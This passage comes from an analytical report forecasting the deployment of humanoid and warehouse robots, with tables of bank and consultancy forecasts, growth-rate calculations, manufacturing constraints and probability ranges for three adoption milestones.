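| Self-driving cars | Six finish a course in a mock city, 2007 | Waymo's public driverless service, 2020 | 13 |
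| Self-driving cars | Google's first driverless ride on public roads, 2015 | Waymo's public driverless service, 2020 | 5 |
| Warehouse picking and stowing | A robot wins Amazon's second contest, 2016 | Six Vulcan robots on trial in one warehouse, 2025 | 9 |
| Humanoids moving totes | Digit's pilots at Amazon and GXO, 2023 | Two more GXO sites, planned for 2027 | 4 |

None of the later uses in the table was wide adoption, so the delays before wide adoption were longer than those shown. The table also leaves out technologies that worked in tests but never spread, such as Amazon's Blue Jay. A forecaster who expected every impressive result to lead to wide adoption would predict many deployments that never happened.

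The early part of the delay could now be much shorter. Developers can install a better model on robots that customers already own, if the hardware is good enough, and train it on the robots' failures. In tests of a method called CLIFT, researchers turned failures into new training examples for a Google robot model, and after two rounds the model was nearly perfect at several precise tasks. If language models keep improving as they have since September 2026, robots could go from occasional success to high reliability at many tasks within a year or two, instead of the decade that picking took.

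The later part is harder to speed up, because customers will probably still want a long trial before they buy more robots. The earlier repeat orders took three or four years. Wide use would therefore probably come at least three to five years after robots could do a job reliably, and five to ten years or more after the first convincing laboratory result. Customers might move faster if the savings were very large or the robots were easy to return.

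A fall in human interventions per hour at customers' sites would be a better signal of coming deployment than another benchmark record. A robot that worked full shifts for several months at close to a person's speed, with less than one intervention a day, would already have passed much of a normal trial. Few humanoid makers publish their intervention rates, although a low rate would be one of their best advertisements.

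## When capable humanoid and warehouse robots may be widely deployed

Few makers publish how often their robots need human intervention, so forecasters mostly have to judge humanoids by sales, prices and laboratory tests. Their estimates of the humanoid market in 2035 range from $15 billion to $750 billion. They disagree partly because they are forecasting different things, so it helps to separate three milestones.

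| Milestone | What has to happen | Closest case so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warehouse picking | Robots of any shape pick over half of all items for a year, across a network of at least 100 warehouses | Amazon's Vulcan, which completed 71% of requests in a small trial in 2025 |
| Single-job humanoids | 600,000 humanoids are in productive deployment in factories and warehouses, even if each does only one job | A few thousand at most |
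| Learning on site | 100,000 robots are in productive deployment after customers' own staff moved them to a new kind of work within days | No well-documented case |

Only the third milestone requires general-purpose robots. Fixed arms alone could meet the first, and humanoids could meet the second even if moving them to a new job still took months of engineering. The 600,000 figure is about the number of industrial robots that factories installed in 2025.

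### Published forecasts

Most of the forecasts come from organizations that can benefit from interest in robots. Morgan Stanley's *Humanoids* (2025) projects more than 1 billion humanoids by 2050, with fairly slow adoption until the mid-2030s. The bank forecast 13 million in use in 2035, according to Investing.com's *Humanoid robots seen as $5 trillion global opportunity at Morgan Stanley* (2025). Goldman Sachs (2024) forecasts shipments rather than robots in use, and warns readers that it may have a conflict of interest. Interact Analysis, which published *Humanoid Robot Revenue to Reach $15bn by 2035* (2026), sells market research, and Roland Berger (2026) is a consultancy that advises manufacturers.

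Rodney Brooks, the best-known skeptic, also has a commercial interest. He founded Rethink Robotics and now has a company called Robust AI, whose mobile robots compete for some of the warehouse work that humanoid makers want. His *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* gives dates before which he does not expect particular technologies to arrive. His *Five new technology predictions for the next decade* adds a prediction about humanoids up to 2036.

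Metaculus, a forecasting platform, combines predictions from volunteers, most of whom presumably don't sell robots. Its question *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) covers only robots for household tasks. Another, *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning*, is about whether a robot that learns new tasks from video will sell for under $20,000.

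| Forecaster | Date | Forecast | Interest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Morgan Stanley | Before May 2025 | 40,000 humanoids in use in the United States in 2030 and 62.7 million in 2050 | Investment bank |
| Morgan Stanley | April–May 2025 | 13 million in use worldwide in 2035 and over 1 billion in 2050 | Investment bank |
| Goldman Sachs | January 2024 | 1.4 million shipments in 2035 | Investment bank |
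| Interact Analysis | May 2026 | Over 700,000 shipments in 2035, worth $15 billion | Sells market research |
| Roland Berger | 2026 | A market of up to $750 billion in 2035 and $4 trillion in 2050 | Sells advice to manufacturers |
| IFR | 2025–2026 | No total for humanoids; single-purpose ones well before general-purpose ones | Robot makers' trade body |
| Brooks | 2025–2026 | Dexterous hands generally available no earlier than 2030; humanoids' hands far worse than human ones beyond 2036 | Has a company making mobile robots |
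| Metaculus | October 2025 | 3.47 million household humanoids sold before 2031 | Volunteer forecasters |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | 74% chance of the $20,000 robot before 2030 | Volunteer forecasters |

These forecasts are hard to reconcile. Interact Analysis expects about $21,000 of revenue per robot. At that price, Roland Berger's upper figure of $750 billion would require sales of 35 million humanoids in 2035, 50 times Interact's forecast, unless much of the money is for something other than robots.

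The household forecast on Metaculus also looks too high. Only 23 people contributed to it, and it exceeds what Morgan Stanley's latest forecast implies for all Chinese humanoids. The other question is about what a shop will sell and at what price, so it could resolve "yes" even if no robot does paid work.

### How the forecasts have moved

At the start of 2026, Morgan Stanley predicted that China would ship 14,000 humanoid robots that year. It raised the forecast to 28,000 and then, in June, to 50,000, according to Global Times' *Morgan Stanley doubles China humanoid robot shipment forecast again* (2026). The bank also raised its forecast for 2030 from 262,000 to 446,000 (The Next Web, 2026).

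Goldman Sachs made a similar change in January 2024, when it quadrupled its forecast of shipments in 2035 from about 350,000 robots to about 1.4 million. It has been slower to respond to the latest sales. Deep News' *Goldman Sachs on "Spring Festival Gala Robots"* (2026) reports that in February the bank kept its forecasts of 51,000 shipments worldwide in 2026 and 76,000 in 2027. Makers shipped about 16,000 robots in the third quarter of 2026, and a quarterly rate less than a fifth higher would be enough to reach the 2027 forecast.

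If forecasters used all the available evidence, their next revision would be as likely to go down as up. A run of upward revisions suggests they have been adjusting too slowly, so shipments over the next year or two may well exceed current forecasts.

The forecasts for 2050 have hardly changed in response to the same evidence. In May 2026, Morgan Stanley still expected 1 billion humanoids in 2050, although it had raised its estimate of the market's value from $5 trillion to $7.5 trillion, according to CnTechPost's *Humanoid robots to consolidate China's export dominance, Morgan Stanley says* (2026). A surge in sales to theme parks and laboratories probably shouldn't change a forecast for 2050 much.

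Prices have fallen faster than Morgan Stanley expected, at least for small robots. In 2025 the bank put the cost of a humanoid in rich countries at $200,000, falling to $150,000 by 2028. By May 2026 Unitree's average price was about $25,000. Unitree's robots are mostly not the kind the bank had in mind for factory work, so its shipment and price forecasts may describe different robots.

Forecasts of what robots will be able to do have diverged. The Metaculus probability of a $20,000 robot that learns from video rose from 45% in October 2025 to 74% in July 2026. Brooks has become more pessimistic about some tasks, such as helping elderly people wash and get out of bed. In 2018 he predicted that no robot would do several of these tasks before 2028, and he now thinks it will take much longer.

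An early Goldman Sachs forecast suggested that humanoids could become economically viable in factories between 2025 and 2028. GXO had still not earned a return on humanoids in late 2026, though the forecast period has two years left.

### From 3,000 humanoids to 600,000

Suppose that 3,000 humanoids were in productive deployment at the end of 2025. This is near the top of what the evidence supports, because some of the robots counted as working that year were probably in trials. If the stock N₀ grows at a constant yearly rate g, the time it takes to reach 600,000 is:

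years = ln(600,000 / N₀) / ln(1 + g)

| Robots at the end of 2025 | Growth of 40% a year | Doubling every year | Tripling every year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 2045 | 2035 | 2031 |
| 3,000 | 2041 | 2033 | 2030 |
| 10,000 | 2038 | 2031 | 2029 |

Getting the starting number wrong by a factor of three moves the date by about three years at 40% growth, but by only one year if the stock triples. The growth rate matters much more, and the evidence for it varies widely:

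| Evidence | Growth per year | When 3,000 would become 600,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agility's income from rentals and services, 2024–2025 | −13% | Never |
| Industrial robots in China, 2005–2016 | 38% | 2042 |
| Industrial robots in six countries, 1974–1985 | 47% | 2039 |
| DHL's agreements with Locus, 2020–2023 | 71% | 2035 |
| Amazon's warehouse robots, 2013–2020 | about 120% | 2032 |
| Waymo's weekly rides, 2023–2026 | about 280% | End of 2029 |
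| Humanoid shipments, first half of 2025 to first half of 2026 | 270–430% | 2029–2030 |

The lowest and highest rates are the least useful. Agility is a single company that is between two robot models. Most of the growth in shipments came from entertainment, research and data collection, and Waymo had already spent more than a decade developing its cars when its rides began to grow quickly.

Amazon is a better guide to how fast an unusually successful robot can be deployed. It had about 1,400 robots in October 2013 and probably 200 times as many by the middle of 2020. But Amazon had one reliable design, owned the supplier and could decide how fast to equip its own buildings. Humanoid makers have none of these advantages in most of their customers' factories, so doubling every year would be a very good result.

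Morgan Stanley's forecast for China implies roughly the same rate. If shipments grow at a constant annual rate from 50,000 in 2026 to 446,000 in 2030, they will total about 990,000. In the first half of 2026, 18% of humanoids worldwide went to factories and warehouses. The same share of 990,000 would be about 180,000, though some of those would be in trials or worn out by 2030. Doubling every year requires 96,000 in productive deployment at the end of 2030, which is consistent with that estimate. Tripling requires 729,000, or nearly three-quarters of everything China is expected to sell, so factories and warehouses would have to buy a much larger share of the robots than they do now.

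Growth need not be constant. If the stock grew by 40% a year until the end of 2028 and then tripled every year, it would pass 600,000 in late 2032, nearly nine years earlier than at a steady 40%. Slow growth until 2028 would therefore be only weak evidence against wide use in the early 2030s, though whether such a jump in growth is plausible depends mostly on AI.

### Why AI might break the pattern

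Past waves of robots improved only as fast as human engineers could improve them. Some forecasters think that AI will soon remove this limit. Their argument has five premises:

1. AI takes over most AI research.
2. The resulting systems make robots reliable at many physical jobs.
3. The robots cost so much less than workers that customers want millions of them.
4. Factories expand fast enough to supply them.
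5. Robots then help to build more robots, which speeds up production again.

The first premise has gained the most support recently. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a November forecast from the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that during 2027 AI will probably reach the point where a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development, although the forecasters want companies and governments to do so.

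Lifland and colleagues' main evidence is a report by METR, a group that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI might account for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI alone was multiplying the pace by about 1.7. In August, even using the most aggressive version of their model, they had estimated less than a 4% chance of this happening by November.

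Before that, their forecasts had changed more gradually. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one AI Futures Project member's median date for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead changed their dates only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The November jump depends heavily on METR's estimate, and METR wouldn't be surprised by a true value anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Lifland and colleagues also couldn't explain why their model had been wrong, and they warn that their quickly written update may contain errors.

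Still, recent mistakes in forecasting AI have mostly been underestimates. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have strong records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months usually took six to 18. Tesla, by contrast, built less than a tenth of the humanoids it had planned for 2025. This is only one company, but it suggests that executives' forecasts are more reliable for software than for robots.

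### From better AI to reliable robots

The second premise extends the argument from computers to physical work. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, because some remote jobs require real-time control and an understanding of how objects move. Binder also notes that people have done skilled work through remotely controlled machines for decades, including underwater construction and surgery. If a person can do a job through a robot, the robot's body must be good enough for that job, and automating it requires only an AI that can control the robot.

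Forecasters could compare how a humanoid performs on its own and with an expert at the controls. If it works at full speed with the expert but fails on its own, it could improve greatly with new software. If it is slow even with the expert, it needs better hardware or a better connection.

Brooks's main objection is that the dexterity of robots in actual use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" through 2036. Binder replies that people with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch, can farm and weld. Both could be right. Humanoids can move bins or sort brackets without anything close to a human hand, so poor dexterity would be a much bigger obstacle to the third milestone than to the second.

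Another objection is that robots have to learn from the physical world, which AI researchers cannot speed up. Developers typically need hundreds of demonstrations to teach a robot one task, and they have no collection of robot data as large as the text on the internet. But robots can practice in parallel, so 100 of them could finish a 50-hour reliability test in half an hour. The general language models that improved so much in late 2026 also weren't built mainly for robots, so progress may need less robot data than developers once thought.

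Some tests take a fixed amount of time. Running more robots for a month can't show whether a motor will last five years in a dusty factory, although harsher conditions can reveal some faults sooner. A very capable AI would probably reduce the time needed to develop a robot that can do the job more than the time needed to develop one that a cautious buyer trusts.

### What capable robots would cost

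If the robots work, demand could be huge because they would quickly pay for themselves. In Binder's example, a $30,000 robot works around the clock and replaces labor that costs $30 an hour. It saves about $5,000 a week, which covers its price in six weeks.

Few workplaces would get that much from a robot. Suppose instead that it produces half as much as a person, works 40 hours a week and costs $10,000 a year to maintain. It would save about $21,000 a year after upkeep and take 17 months to pay for itself. That is still shorter than the two or three years many buyers would accept for a machine with a five-year life. But if someone had to spend half of each shift helping the robot, it would save nothing. The third premise therefore depends far more on the second than on the price of motors.

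Prices should also fall as production grows. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd starts from a cost of about $100,000 per humanoid and output of perhaps 10,000 a year, and suggests that each doubling of production might cut costs by 20%, as it did for solar energy. Ten doublings would bring the cost down to about $11,000. The 20% is uncertain, since the reduction in other industries has ranged from 5% to 40%. At 5%, ten doublings would bring the cost down only to about $60,000.

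### Factories and parts

Even if software improved overnight, companies would still have to manufacture the robots. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, written for the research organization Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate how fast production could grow. Humanoid production had been doubling every six months, but they consider this trend anomalous because production started from almost nothing and most buyers did not want the robots for productive work.

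Wartime production is one source of comparisons for how quickly robot production could grow. American output of fighter planes grew by a factor of 1.25 a year before the Second World War and 2.8 a year during it. Synthetic rubber took four years to become a large industry in the United States, even with wartime urgency and government money. In the most comparable cases, a sudden need multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2.

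Denain and Rivière then suppose that humanoids can do most manual work at the end of 2027, when factories are making about 200,000 a year. Growth at wartime rates would bring production to 10–30 million a year by the end of 2030. But new factories take six to nine months to build in China if cost is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting a car plant in the United States takes six to ten months.

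The scarcest parts are reducers, the gearboxes that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and a typical humanoid uses six, so current output could supply at most 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other machine used any. The limit is the same for cycloidal reducers, since the world makes 2 million a year and a typical humanoid uses four. A robot with very dexterous hands might need three times as many reducers. But reducers are much easier to make than computer chips, and output could grow 10 to 30 times by 2030 if demand is strong.

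After allowing for these limits, Denain and Rivière conclude that 1.5–3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5–10 million is plausible. They assume that people, not superintelligent AI, run the expansion.

Even the lowest of these figures is more than twice the 600,000 needed for the single-job milestone. If humanoids became reliable enough by 2028, shortages of factories and parts might delay the milestone by a year or two, but could not delay it into the 2040s. Such shortages matter much more for a forecast of a billion humanoids.

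### Robots building robots

Binder estimates that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year. Binder used American data on what 402 industries buy from one another and what equipment they own to calculate how fast the whole economy could grow if robots and computer chips replaced all its workers. With construction delays included, the calculated doubling time was still well under two years.

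A much simpler model shows why removing the need for workers makes such a difference. Let k be the value of machines and buildings needed to produce a dollar of output a year, s the share of output that goes into new ones, and d the share that wears out each year. Output then grows at the rate:

g = s/k − d

If k is 3, d is 5% and the economy reinvests a fifth of its output, growth is 1.7% a year. Reinvesting everything would raise growth to 28%. Today, building that many factories would be pointless because nobody would be available to work in them. Robots would remove that constraint. An economy that made mostly machinery would grow faster still, because its k is probably lower than that of an economy full of houses and shops.

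The calculation shows how fast an automated economy could grow, but not when one will exist. Binder notes that current AI is not close to doing everything people can, and that the automated sector would start from almost nothing. In Binder's model of the transition, total production takes several years to double, while robot production rises from near zero to tens of millions within a few years. This is faster than Denain and Rivière consider likely, partly because they leave out any help from robots.

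Estimates of when robots could number in the hundreds of millions or more vary even more widely. In Asterisk's debate *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, one participant thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype with human abilities to between 100 million and a billion practical robots. A commenter in *How quickly could robots scale up*, the LessWrong discussion of Todd's estimates, guesses that production could reach a billion a year within about a year of superintelligence. Zaccone and colleagues also tested an extreme case in which robots start building robots early, and found that humanoids could equal people in number by 2050. They call this a boundary of their model, not a forecast.

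Almost none of this affects the three milestones. Human-run factories can make 600,000 humanoids, so a forecaster can reject the fifth premise and still expect wide use in the early 2030s.

### The case for slower adoption

Brooks argues that people confuse the speed of research with the speed of deployment. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, he says that successful software typically takes 20 years or more to spread, and hardware takes longer. In 1987 he saw a talk about a car driving itself on a German freeway, and in 2012 he rode in a predecessor of Waymo's cars. By August 2026 Waymo was clearly ahead in the United States but still had a tiny share of the cars on the road. Brooks thinks a technology needs more than 50 years of large-scale deployment to reshape the whole economy.

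When a reader suggested that generative AI might shorten these periods, Brooks replied that people had made the same mistake with all the earlier technologies. His warning is fair, but it doesn't address the specific reason to expect a change, which is that AI may take over the research itself. Waymo's history can support either side, because it took decades to make the cars work, but rides then grew about fortyfold in under three years.

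Brooks's longest periods also apply to a bigger change than any of the three milestones. A stock of 600,000 humanoids would be about an eighth of the number of industrial robots in use today, and those robots have not made factory workers obsolete. Amazon passed 600,000 robots more than ten years after buying Kiva, and reached a million after about 13.

Surveys of AI researchers show a similar gap between ability and use. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), cites a survey whose median date was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor. A year earlier, the medians were 2060 and 2164. Respondents evidently did not think that ability would quickly lead to use. However, a delay of 69 years seems far too long for machines that really could do everything better,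 and changing the wording of the questions can move the answers by 10 to 15 years.

Binder accepts that adoption takes time but calls a few years of delay a rounding error, given that nobody knows whether human-level AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable if the question is whether rapid growth will ever happen, but it doesn't help a warehouse manager deciding whether to sign a ten-year lease, because a five-year delay would largely determine that decision.

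Reorganizing work is probably the largest source of delay. Customers have taken three or four years to go from a first trial to a large repeat order, and factory robots took 8 to 12 years to spread from the first user to half the major firms in an industry. Binder expects AI workers to spread more like newly arrived skilled laborers, who can fit into a company without anyone redesigning it. A robot that passed the on-site learning test would fit in this way, but a humanoid that needs engineers for each new job is much more like past machines.

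Safety approval will slow some robots more than others. The international standard for balancing robots is unlikely before 2028, and Brooks expects walking humanoids to remain too dangerous to work near people unless their mechanical design changes. Binder replies that strict rules in one place would push the robots to more permissive countries, because those countries would profit from them. China already has a program to put humanoids into regular use before its standards are ready. Makers can also use wheels instead of legs, so safety rules may affect the shape of the first 600,000 humanoids more than when they are deployed.

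### Ranges for the three milestones

The dates below are judgments based on the evidence so far, and no formula produces them. Each is for the end of the year.

| Milestone | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robots pick over half the items in a large warehouse network | 2029 | 2032 | 2041 |
| 600,000 humanoids in productive deployment | 2030 | 2034 | 2044 |
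| 100,000 robots moved to new work by customers' own staff | 2030 | 2035 | 2048 |

Warehouse picking comes first because it needs fairly few robots. A robot that picks 200 items an hour for 20 hours a day, 300 days a year, can pick 1.2 million items a year. An operator that picks 10 billion items a year would need about 4,200 of these robots to pick half of them, and 10,000 would leave plenty of spare capacity for the holiday season. Amazon already has over a million robots, so making a few thousand more would be easy.

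The robots don't have to handle every product either. If they can pick three-quarters of the items in the buildings that have them, they need to be in buildings that handle two-thirds of the volume. The main uncertainty is how fast an operator can refit that many buildings. Seven years after Amazon bought Kiva, it had Kiva robots in only 15% of its fulfillment centers, and repeating that pace would push the date toward 2040.

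The estimate for humanoids is close to the path in which the stock doubles every year, with some chance that AI causes a jump. A rough calculation gives about a 40% chance that customers will have 600,000 humanoids at work by the end of 2032. It assumes a 70% chance that AI takes over most AI research by the end of 2028. If that happens, it assumes a 60% chance that humanoids become reliable at several factory jobs by 2030, and then a 60% chance that customers put 600,000 to work within two more years. The chance of all three is about 25% (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6). If at least one of them fails, ordinary progress and government support might still give a 20% chance of reaching 600,000, which adds about 15 percentage points.

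The last 60% is the least certain of these numbers, because customers would have to move faster than any have so far. If it were 20%, the total would fall to about 27%. If customers shortened the time from trial to repeat order to a year, the middle estimate would move from 2034 to about 2032. But if fixed arms and wheeled carriers took most of the simple jobs, humanoids might not reach 600,000 until the late 2030s, although the warehouse milestone could then come sooner.

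On-site learning depends most on AI, so its forecast has the widest range. A robot that needs only instructions and a few corrections could spread through small factories that could never afford robot engineers, and humanoid sales would probably jump too. But if developers still need hundreds of demonstrations and weeks of testing for each job, 100,000 robots could be in use for years without meeting the test.

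A deliberate slowdown in AI development would delay on-site learning more than the other two milestones. If a slowdown began in 2027 and lasted five years, on-site learning might move to about 2039, while humanoids doing a single job could still spread using software close to today's. The three dates are linked because any advance that lets robots identify and grasp unfamiliar objects helps with all three milestones. If robots are picking most items in a large warehouse network by 2029, the other two dates should move earlier.
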